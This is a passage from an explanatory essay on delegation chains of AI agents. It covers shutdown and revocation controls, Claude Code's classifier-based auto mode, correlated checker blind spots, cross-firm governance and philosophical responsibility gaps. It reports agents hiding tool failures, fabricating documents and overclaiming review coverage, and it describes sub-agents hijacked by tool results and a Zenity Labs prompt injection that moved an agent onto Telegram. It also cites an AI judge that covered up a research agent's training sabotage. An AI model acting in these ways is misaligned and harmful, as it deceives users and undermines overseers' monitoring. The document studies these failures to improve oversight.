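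When someone shuts down an orchestrator, the sub-agents it created can keep running with nobody in charge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests three controls: a shutdown signal that each agent passes to its own sub-agents, a fixed lifespan after which an agent stops by itself, and a limit on how many agents may run at once. The lifespan is the most reliable of these for a single agent, since it works even if the signal gets lost.

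Revocation is weaker than a hard limit because something has to trigger it. If a $1,900 payment to a sham supplier looks like any other payment, the breaker never trips. Stopping a chain also doesn't undo what it has done, and may leave a job half finished, with the money gone and no delivery address on the order. Tomašev and colleagues base the response on whether the task is reversible. The system can hand a failed but reversible subtask to another agent, but it should stop the work or bring in a person when an irreversible and critical task fails.

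### Vouching for agents out of sight

An orchestrator can in principle read the logs of every agent below it if they all belong to one firm, but often can't if the chain crosses firms. Suppose firm A's agent delegates to firm B's agent, which delegates part of the work to firm C's. Firm A may have no contract with firm C, firm B may not want its client to learn who its supplier is, and the three firms may use different monitoring systems.

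When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed summary, such as a note that a subtask is complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of processor time used. A then monitors B's ability to check C, without checking C itself. To do this, A needs grounds to trust B's methods, which a third party might certify. B delivers the finished work with the chain of attestations, and A verifies B's own part and that B properly verified C's part. Longer chains repeat the procedure. A claims any damages from B, and B from C, unless a liability firebreak stops the claims at a preset point.

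The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the work deserved 0.87 or that B looked at it.

Cryptography can do better for some tasks. With a zero-knowledge proof, C can prove that it ran a particular program on particular data and got a particular result, without revealing the data. But this requires writing the task as a program, which nobody can do for "find a reputable supplier". Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep splitting tasks until software can verify each piece. Where subjective judgement remains, each agent would put down a deposit and lose it if a panel of human experts or AI agents rules against it. They acknowledge that strong verification adds delay and computing cost, and that people with little money may end up with unverified work.

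### How a model-based check decides

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces approval prompts with a model-based check, is a good case to follow step by step because Anthropic has described it in detail.

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code first drops standing permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Users often set these up for convenience, and they would keep the most dangerous commands from ever reaching the check. Each action then meets up to three filters:

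1. An allowlist passes tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, along with narrow kinds of action that the user has already approved.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

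The classifier works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. It applies more than twenty default rules about what to block, then the exceptions to those rules, then evidence of what the user wanted. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it releases a few dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

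When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Anthropic deliberately hides everything the agent writes about its own actions, so that the agent can't get a bad command allowed by writing that the user has already approved it. Anthropic also hides whatever the agent's tools return, since a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.

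Some material is hidden from the classifier, so if an agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But in Anthropic's tests, adding the hidden material made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. A version that saw only commands, without the user's messages, let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

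Auto mode still let through 17 per cent of a small set of real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, it took a request like "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Whose consent the checker sees

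Delegation makes consent harder to judge. A sub-agent in Claude Code runs under the same checks as the main agent, but its record of the conversation begins with the orchestrator's order, where the user's message would normally be. Because the classifier treats user messages as evidence of what the user has authorised, anything the orchestrator orders looks, in that record, like something the user asked for.

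Suppose a user asks an orchestrator agent to tidy up some old branches (parallel versions of a project). The orchestrator tells a sub-agent to delete every branch on the shared server that is more than a month old. The sub-agent's checker receives what looks like an explicit user request for the deletion, and it cannot detect that the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at delegation, when the user's actual words are still available, and the classifier can block the handoff. Anthropic runs another check when the sub-agent returns its results, because something the sub-agent read may have hijacked it. This check covers the sub-agent's full history of actions, but it can only attach a warning. The orchestrator still receives the results and decides what to do with them.

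Anthropic explains this for a single handoff. If the same procedure repeats further down, the check on the second handoff compares the sub-agent's new order with the orchestrator's order, not with the user's own words. Each check could then be correct while the chain drifts from what the user asked for. For example, "restock the supply room" plausibly covers "get the best price on paper", which plausibly covers "order a full pallet", which plausibly covers "rent somewhere to store it", although the office manager never agreed to rent anything.

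Attenuation doesn't have this weakness. If each agent's permissions lie within those of the agent above it, they also lie within the permissions first granted. But each instruction can be plausibly authorised by the one before it without the last being plausibly authorised by the first. A designer could give every checker the manager's original sentence, which would catch the storage unit. This would help less in deciding whether to accept a supplier's payment terms, because the sentence is too short to settle that.

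### Experiments on handoffs

Experiments show that information also gets lost on the way up, and that agents often fail to report the loss. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks that were impossible in the test environment, without telling the models so. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the models answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5 per cent of tasks on average. When the user asked for a document that didn't exist online, in 45 per cent of cases the agent wrote and saved a fake version without disclosing that it was fake.

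Guo and colleagues count a final report as deceptive if it makes a task look more successful than the record of the agent's actions does, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Nobody had given these agents a reason to lie. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems reduced the rate of concealment from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent in the three models where they tested this.

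Many of their tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Without that requirement, the same three models concealed failures 22.5 to 40 percentage points less often. Yet *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* ranks structured handoffs, in which agents fill in set fields instead of writing free text, among the most effective controls for chains. The two findings are compatible if the form lets an agent report a failure or leave a field blank. In the Australian example, a booking agent receives a travel request with the departure airport left blank, so it stops and asks. If the form accepted only a valid airport, the agent filling it in might invent one.

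In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested whether an orchestrator does better than an agent working alone. They asked four models for facts such as the release years of books and the growth rates of countries. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In two others, an orchestrator without web access passed questions to sub-agents running on the same model and saw only their final answers. The orchestrator had to delegate in one of these and could choose whether to in the other.

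Delegation made little difference to accuracy on facts from before the models' training ended. On newer facts, which the models had to look up, the single agent was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent under forced delegation and 64 per cent under optional delegation. Results varied a good deal around these averages, and one of the four models usually did better when it had to delegate.

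The gap was wider when something went wrong during a search. If a website refused access to a page, the single agent still answered about 73 per cent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent under forced delegation and 52 per cent under optional delegation. A plausible explanation is that a single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, while an orchestrator learns of it only if the sub-agent mentions it. This explanation is incomplete, because the arrangements didn't run into the same refusals and instructing sub-agents to report failed searches brought only limited gains.

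Some errors began in the instructions passed down the chain. One orchestrator was asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, but told its sub-agent to find the year of a song with that title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015. A checker that compared the answer with the orchestrator's instruction would have found nothing wrong.

Delegation clearly helps when there is a lot to read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had six models review collections of files containing planted defects, in 1,200 runs. Agents had to use sub-agents in half the runs and were not allowed to in the other half. A file counted as opened if the agent or a sub-agent saw at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

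| | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

With sub-agents, the models read more and found more defects, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user, by claiming full coverage or not mentioning the gap, rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. Misleading reports still fell from 46 per cent of all runs to about 31 per cent, because fewer reviews were incomplete. A manager who wants defects found should probably prefer delegation, but there is less reason to prefer it if the manager relies on the agent to admit what it skipped.

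The comparison doesn't show where the admissions were lost. A sub-agent may not have reported that it skipped a file, or the main agent may have left that report out of its summary. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its own documentation for one of the models, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They also deliberately made their tasks demanding, so the rates shouldn't be taken as typical of all delegated work.

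None of these experiments measures what happens beyond one level of delegation between agents. Guo and colleagues studied a single agent reporting to a person. Stojanovska and colleagues had one orchestrator and one layer of sub-agents, and Smyth and colleagues compared delegation with no delegation. Liu's chain had eight agents, but they didn't report to one another on assigned work. Multiplying the loss at one handoff by the number of handoffs wouldn't reliably estimate the loss over a longer chain, because an agent in the middle may catch an omission as well as add one.

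### Checkers that fail together

A firm that doubts one model-based check can add a second to check the first, and a third to check the second. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and an action goes through only if all three miss it. Together they let through 0.1 per cent of dangerous actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent, the same as a single checker, if they always miss the same actions.

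Even a partial overlap in what checkers miss greatly raises their combined miss rate. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and half of those misses come from a blind spot they all share. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot cannot bring the combined miss rate below 5 per cent. The three together miss 5.01 per cent, about fifty times the 0.1 per cent that three independent checkers would miss.

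Language models seem to share blind spots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, who found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't translate directly into a miss rate for checkers that only allow or block, but it suggests that their errors may not be independent.

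Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name. Although they ran on different models, other agents took this file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't there.

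Giving checkers different information can matter as much as giving them different models. Anthropic does this by hiding tool results from the classifier that checks the agent. Text on a malicious web page may mislead the agent, but it can't mislead the classifier, which never receives it. When several checkers vote, a designer can also hide each one's verdict from the others, because language models tend to agree with an apparent majority.

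Adding checkers also increases false alarms if any one of them can block an action. Three independent checkers that each block 1 per cent of harmless actions will together block almost 3 per cent. In the counting example, this would raise the number of false alarms at four levels from 312 to about 930.

No matter how many checkers a firm adds, nothing checks the last one. The firm can end the series with a hard limit, which requires no judgment, or with a person, who gets tired. It can also test the checkers together by planting actions it knows are dangerous and counting how many get through. This measures the combined miss rate directly, including the effect of any correlation between the checkers' misses, but only for the kinds of danger the firm thought to plant. The results need to show what each checker caught, because good later checks can hide a poor early one.

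### Chains that cross organisations

All these controls depend on someone having the power to install them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that all their agents share.

In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the restocking, sourcing, negotiating and ordering agents all belong to the office manager's firm, the firm can issue all the tokens, read all the logs and shut everything down. Nothing outside the firm prevents it from doing these things well, though it may still fail to.

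The second tier is federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents under jointly agreed rules or those of a platform. The negotiating agent might deal with a supplier's sales agent on an online marketplace. Attenuation still limits the authority the firm hands over, but the sales agent also holds authority from the supplier, which the firm can neither see nor reduce. The firm can cancel its own tokens, but it can't shut down the supplier's sub-agents. Neither organisation's logs and monitoring cover activity inside the other's systems.

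Mistakes also become harder to reverse. Once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation or sent it data, the firm can undo this only through the other side's cooperation, a contract clause or a court, all of which work at human speed. Even a structured handoff can fail, because a field labelled "deadline" may mean the dispatch date to one firm and the delivery date to the other. The firm also may not know which model the supplier's checker runs on. If both firms bought from the same AI company, two checks that look independent may miss the same errors.

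The organisations can fix some of these problems together by defining their terms, requiring a common message format, testing their agents jointly and agreeing on a period for cancelling large orders. The marketplace can suspend agents that behave suspiciously. But some failures benefit the firms whose agents cause them. If pricing agents learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, customers pay more and the sellers have little reason to investigate, so the rules have to make monitoring compulsory.

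In the third tier, open environments, no authority governs all the agents. The sourcing agent might find an unknown supplier on the web and deal with whatever agent answers. Nobody has certified that agent's monitoring, so the firm has little reason to trust its attestations unless the firm can verify them itself. The sensible default is to distrust that agent and to contain and check every interaction.

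A firm can enter this tier without noticing, for example when a customer sends an agent to use a service built for people. An attacker can also pull an agent out of the environment the firm controls. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this with hidden instructions that made an agent set up a new chat connection and then take messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. A list of permitted services, enforced outside the model, would block such a connection. The $2,000 limit on the company card would still apply, whoever controlled the agent at the other end.

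## Arguments about responsibility when no person approved the act

The ordering agent's $1,900 payment to a sham supplier was within the card's limit, and no person approved it. The office manager didn't choose the supplier, and the company that built the agent had never heard of it. Most philosophers hold a person responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone in such a chain meets those conditions, and about how much it matters if nobody does.

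### Many hands

Governments faced this difficulty before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thinks the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He would judge each official personally, by asking whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

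Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that investigators applying these tests in a large organisation should describe the outcome narrowly. They may find nobody who caused all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but they can probably find the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Not knowing which subordinate would neglect which procedure is also a weak excuse for an executive, because some kinds of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them.

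By that standard, the office manager can't escape responsibility by saying they had never heard of the sham supplier. Supplier fraud is common, so anyone who lets software pay unfamiliar suppliers should expect some of them to be fraudulent. The manager's responsibility depends on whether they took reasonable precautions, such as requiring a list of approved suppliers.

Thompson accepts that personal responsibility may still not account for all the harm from a financial crisis or an oil spill, because the damage can exceed the sum of what the individuals involved did. He therefore wants organisations to make named people responsible for monitoring the organisation's design and correcting its defects, so that the next inquiry will know whom to blame. He criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to judge individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared",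 so reformers couldn't tell from it whose job to change.

Agents, not people, carry out most of the steps in a delegation chain. The only people involved in the $1,900 payment were the manager, whoever set up the agents, and the staff of the companies that built them. This makes it easier to list who might be responsible, but each of them was further from the payment than a purchasing clerk would have been and can more plausibly say that they didn't know about it.

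### Machines that nobody can predict

With some machines, everyone involved may be able to plead ignorance successfully. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory undermines this arrangement, because no manual can describe behaviour the machine hasn't yet learned.

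Matthias describes an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He thinks it doesn't help to know that 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best performance, because a statistic can't rule out a particular failure.

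Matthias also considers having a person check the machine's work. One example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast or handles too many variables for them to follow. Similar arguments against per-action review appeared about twenty years later. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

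Matthias's argument is stronger about the particular act than about the decision to use the machine. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. In a delegation chain, responsibility for the decision to use the machine may be the main point. Whoever let an agent pay unvetted suppliers could have predicted that this would sometimes go wrong, even though nobody predicted the payment to the sham supplier. The kind of statistic that Matthias dismisses is what that person needed. There was also a safer alternative, since an employee could have placed the order.

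Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society has to take on large technology firms such as Apple and Google, as well as rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". Better predictions wouldn't solve that problem, because it is about power.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias describes only one kind of gap, and that it isn't entirely new. Bureaucracies and companies could already cause harm for which no individual deserved the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four forms of responsibility, each of which AI can weaken.

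| Gap | What is missing | Example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | A similar case in a delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that nobody could individually predict or prevent | Nobody is at fault for the payment to the sham supplier |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own conduct to others | A doctor who can't explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to the patient | The manager can't say why the firm chose this supplier |
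| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to a forum | A contractor that can't or won't disclose why its software made mistakes over welfare benefits | A city can't explain why its agents rejected a bid |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | A technology manager who sincerely thinks that harm to users isn't her concern | Everyone assumes that somebody else's software checks the suppliers |

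Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that gaps in culpability matter because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and because victims may go without compensation. But closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a complete log would help the manager explain the payment without making anyone culpable, and a rule that the firm must pay would compensate a victim but wouldn't help anyone explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to believe that new technology or new law alone can close the gaps.

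Active responsibility deserves the most attention from a firm that wants to replace reviewers with automated controls. The vendor of the sourcing agent may assume that the firm keeps a list of approved suppliers, and the firm may assume that the vendor's checks will catch fraud. If both are mistaken, a precaution is missing even though nothing has gone wrong yet and there is nobody to blame.

### Blame without control

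A firm could try to fill the gap by naming someone as responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when an automated system fails, a person with little real control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on the operators, although the design of the technology had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

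Per-action review can make a clerk answerable for losses the clerk could have done almost nothing to prevent. A clerk who has to approve 900 payments a day, at 30 seconds each, has no time to find out whether the suppliers exist. When a payment goes to a fraudster, the log shows the clerk's approval, and the firm can name the clerk to the auditor as the person who approved it.

Philosophers and lawyers met the same problem in the debate over autonomous weapons. An army could claim to be in control because it had placed an operator "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists reasons why this isn't enough: the operator often has too little information and too little time, and tends to accept whatever the system proposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore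 set out to define what real control requires. Their account has two conditions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply to AI agents:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

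The office chain tracks the manager's wish for a reputable supplier only if a different wish could have led to a different order. If the word "reputable" disappeared at the second handoff, the ordering agent would have paid the same supplier whether or not the manager wanted a reputable one, so tracking fails even if a clerk approved the payment. Tracing fails if the manager doesn't know that the agents can pay new suppliers and nobody else has taken charge of that risk.

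Neither condition requires a person to approve each act, so automated controls can help meet both. An enforced list of approved suppliers preserves a reason that might otherwise get lost between prompts. A list works less well when the harm comes from a pattern of decisions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages email for the head of a research group and declines meetings on her behalf. It has a good reason for each refusal, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. She cares about supervising students, but no single refusal would have shown her that anything was wrong.

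### Whether a gap matters

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Society accepts this, and it could accept the same of AI if the technology reduced the overall risk, kept the risk to each person to a minimum, and failed as rarely as was technically feasible. Königs also questions whether responsibility gaps are a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, count him among those who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

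The comparison with bridges works only if people know what reasonable care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this is in dispute for AI, so Simpson and Müller come close to assuming what they need to show. A firm could fairly write off $1,900 as a cost of doing business if any competent firm would have had the same controls, but that is hard to establish while competent firms disagree about which controls a chain of agents needs.

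Baum and colleagues argue that someone must answer for a harm even when nobody was at fault. They separate answerability, the duty to give reasons for one's conduct, from blame. In their view, a person who deploys an agent must answer for any harm of a kind that their role required them to guard against, even if they couldn't have foreseen it on that occasion. A rival view, which they take from the philosopher David Shoemaker, holds that people can't be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity in that situation to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the deployer had an earlier opportunity, when choosing precautions.

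The manager would therefore owe the finance director an explanation for the sham supplier. If the agent ignored the manager's settings, the vendor would owe one too. Each would be answerable for all of the harm, not just a share of it. If this is right, AI agents tend to leave several people answerable rather than none, and the practical difficulty is deciding who should answer first.

This closes one gap, but only by requiring an explanation, which is less than the other gaps demand. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. They also set aside deployments with several interacting agents or several principals, which excludes most delegation chains. A firm might misuse the idea by declaring a junior manager answerable for a system whose precautions somebody else chose. Their argument wouldn't support this, since it depends on the person having had a real opportunity to take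 precautions, but the manager would need to be able to prove that they had no such opportunity.

### Sanctions that miss the agent

Even if a person is always held responsible for what an agent does, that may prevent less harm than an employee's fear of dismissal does. Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues this in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* with the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the run to finish by loosening a tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that reveals the problem. Unlike a scientist, the agent has no career to protect, so if the task rewards only a finished run, it may take the shortcut even when it correctly predicts that this will hide an error.

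One reply is that nobody punishes autopilots or medical devices either. Society holds companies liable for them, which gives the companies a reason to make them safe. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, but liability affects the agent only through what the company does beforehand, such as restricting its permissions or requiring separate approval for risky changes. If the company takes no such precautions, liability applies only after the damage is done.

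Giving agents something to lose might make matters worse, because an agent could resist shutdown or conceal its mistakes to keep its authority. A firm also cannot assume that a second model will keep the first in check. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

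The argument applies better to deliberate shortcuts than to honest mistakes. A clerk who feared dismissal might also have believed the sham supplier, though fear might have prompted a phone call first. DeBardeleben doesn't measure how much sanctions improve employees' conduct, so the size of the loss is unknown. If it is large, a firm has to make up for it with external restrictions on its agents, and a human approver at the end of the chain is only one way to do that.

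### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga make a stronger claim than any of these. They argue that under certain conditions, nobody can legitimately divide responsibility, however good the records are.

Their model is a group of people and AI agents who influence one another. For each type of outcome, the group's members receive shares of responsibility, and AI agents can receive shares too. A division is legitimate if it satisfies four axioms:

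1. Attributability: a member bears a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: a member's share can't exceed the probability with which it could foresee the outcome, given what it did and what it knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The model also gives each AI agent an autonomy score, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. The other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.9 on both has an autonomy score of 0.81.

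The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and *a* the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga first argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because the outcome depends on agents whose behaviour the others can't fully predict. The proof then takes three steps:

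1. Some outcomes arise only from the interaction inside the loop. Nobody outside the loop affects them, so by attributability only the *n* members can bear a share.
2. By the foreseeability bound, each member's share is at most 1 − *a*. Together they can bear at most *n*(1 − *a*).
3. By completeness, the shares must add up to 1, which requires *n*(1 − *a*) ≥ 1. This is the same as *a* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*. If autonomy exceeds that threshold, no division satisfies the axioms.

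Suppose the office manager is in a loop with two agents. The sourcing agent proposes a supplier, the negotiating agent brings back a price, and the manager's comments change what the sourcing agent looks for next. With three members, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the less autonomous of the two agents scores 0.8, each member can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility. Together the three can bear at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 is left over.

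According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, audits and oversight boards can't remove this remainder while autonomy stays the same, because they don't change what the members could foresee. A control that lowers autonomy can remove it, however. If a list of approved suppliers halved the probability that the sourcing agent acts outside what the manager would approve, the agent's autonomy would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Each member could then bear up to 0.6, and there would not need to be a remainder. Better reporting to the manager would also help if it made the agents' beliefs easier to predict before they acted.

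### Testing the theorem

The theorem doesn't show that depth destroys accountability. It requires a feedback loop that includes a person, so a one-way chain escapes it at any depth and any level of autonomy. The original office chain, in which the manager gives one instruction and the work passes down to the ordering agent, is one of these. Longer loops also raise the threshold:

| Members in the loop | Autonomy threshold | Most the members can bear together at autonomy 0.8 | Left over |
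|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0 |

The theorem is therefore most restrictive when one person works back and forth with one agent, which is nearly the shallowest form of delegation. A deep chain may contain a short loop like this, but the restriction then comes from the loop rather than from the chain's depth.

Longer loops leave less responsibility unassigned because the extra shares go to AI agents. In a loop of five with one person, the person still bears at most 0.2, and the other 0.8 goes to software. An agent can't face consequences as a person or a firm can, so a share assigned to it isn't accountability in Bovens's sense. If only people could bear shares, the loop of three would leave 0.8 unassigned instead of 0.4, and a loop with one person would fall short at any autonomy above zero. That last result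 is a reason to suspect that the cap on foresight is too strict, since few people would deny that someone can be fully responsible for using a slightly unpredictable tool.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also make an invalid inference from autonomy to foresight. They argue that autonomous agents limit how much *information* a member has about the outcome, and infer that the member must give the outcome a low *probability*. But if the loop overpays for paper on 95 per cent of orders, the manager can expect the next overpayment with 95 per cent confidence while knowing nothing about how the agents reason. An autonomy of 0.8 therefore wouldn't limit the manager's foresight to 0.2.

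Rare accidents cause the opposite problem. Suppose three people, working without any AI, each correctly put the chance of an accident at 1 per cent. Under the foreseeability bound, they can bear at most 3 per cent of the responsibility between them, but completeness requires their shares to total 100 per cent. The axioms can therefore conflict even without autonomous agents or feedback loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100 per cent. They derive this assumption from a legal test for identifying causes, which doesn't establish how much anyone foresaw.

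The paper's numerical examples don't test the model against real systems. It uses invented autonomy scores for a hospital and a trading firm, and both come out below the threshold of 0.67, the hospital at 0.175 and the trading firm at 0.62. It also runs the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which it describes as a check of internal consistency, and leaves the measurement of deployed systems to future work.

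Apart from the mathematics, there are good reasons to reject the two axioms on which the result mostly depends. Strict liability can make a party pay for harm it couldn't foresee, which is inconsistent with the cap. Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, but Baum and colleagues write that "Responsibility is not a pie". Thompson, in *Restoring Responsibility*, likewise holds that one official can be more responsible than another without each owing a proportionate share of compensation. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the result depends on assigning responsibility to individuals, and suggest assigning it to coalitions instead.

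They defend completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, under which each of several wrongdoers is liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. This doctrine supports their view that no part of a harm should go unassigned, but it does so by giving up shares that add up to 1. Three wrongdoers are each liable for everything, although the victim can recover the loss only once. If the vendor and the firm that set up the agents were jointly and severally liable for the $1,900, a court could order either to repay all of it and leave the two to decide how to split it.

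## Experiments comparing human reviewers with automated checks

Several experiments from 2026 offer evidence on whether a person or a program stops more of an agent's mistakes, which matters to a firm that may have to answer for them. Nearly all the experiments involved a single agent whose actions or results a person could inspect directly. Anthropic published the largest in August, when it made a model-based check the default in Claude Code.

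### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands.

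The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6 per cent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

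A firm that used both a human reviewer and the automated check, and let either one block a command, would stop 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check would stop alone. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and a review takes 30 seconds, the firm would pay for about 1,460 hours of human review for each extra dangerous command it stopped.

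The testers rarely caught commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 14.6 per cent of the commands that it blocked, but only 5.2 per cent (6 of 116) of those that it wrongly allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Commands that a language model misclassifies as harmless presumably often look harmless to people too.

The share of commands stopped also depends on who makes the final decision. If the classifier only flagged commands and a person then decided, and people behaved as they did in this study, the firm would stop only the 137 commands that both blocked, or 13 per cent. That figure is probably too low, since most people would look harder at a command that came with a warning. But Claude Code sometimes asks the user to approve an action that the classifier has blocked. For the worst categories, such as sending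 a firm's secrets elsewhere, Anthropic designed the classifier so that the user cannot override it, and a user who wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Still, the decline is of the kind Turan had to assume. But Turan's simulated reviewer was too good, since it began without errors and never caught less than 20 per cent, while real testers caught less than that even when fresh. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of what they missed. Rest breaks might bring a tired reviewer back to 17 per cent, but five in six dangerous commands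 would still get through.

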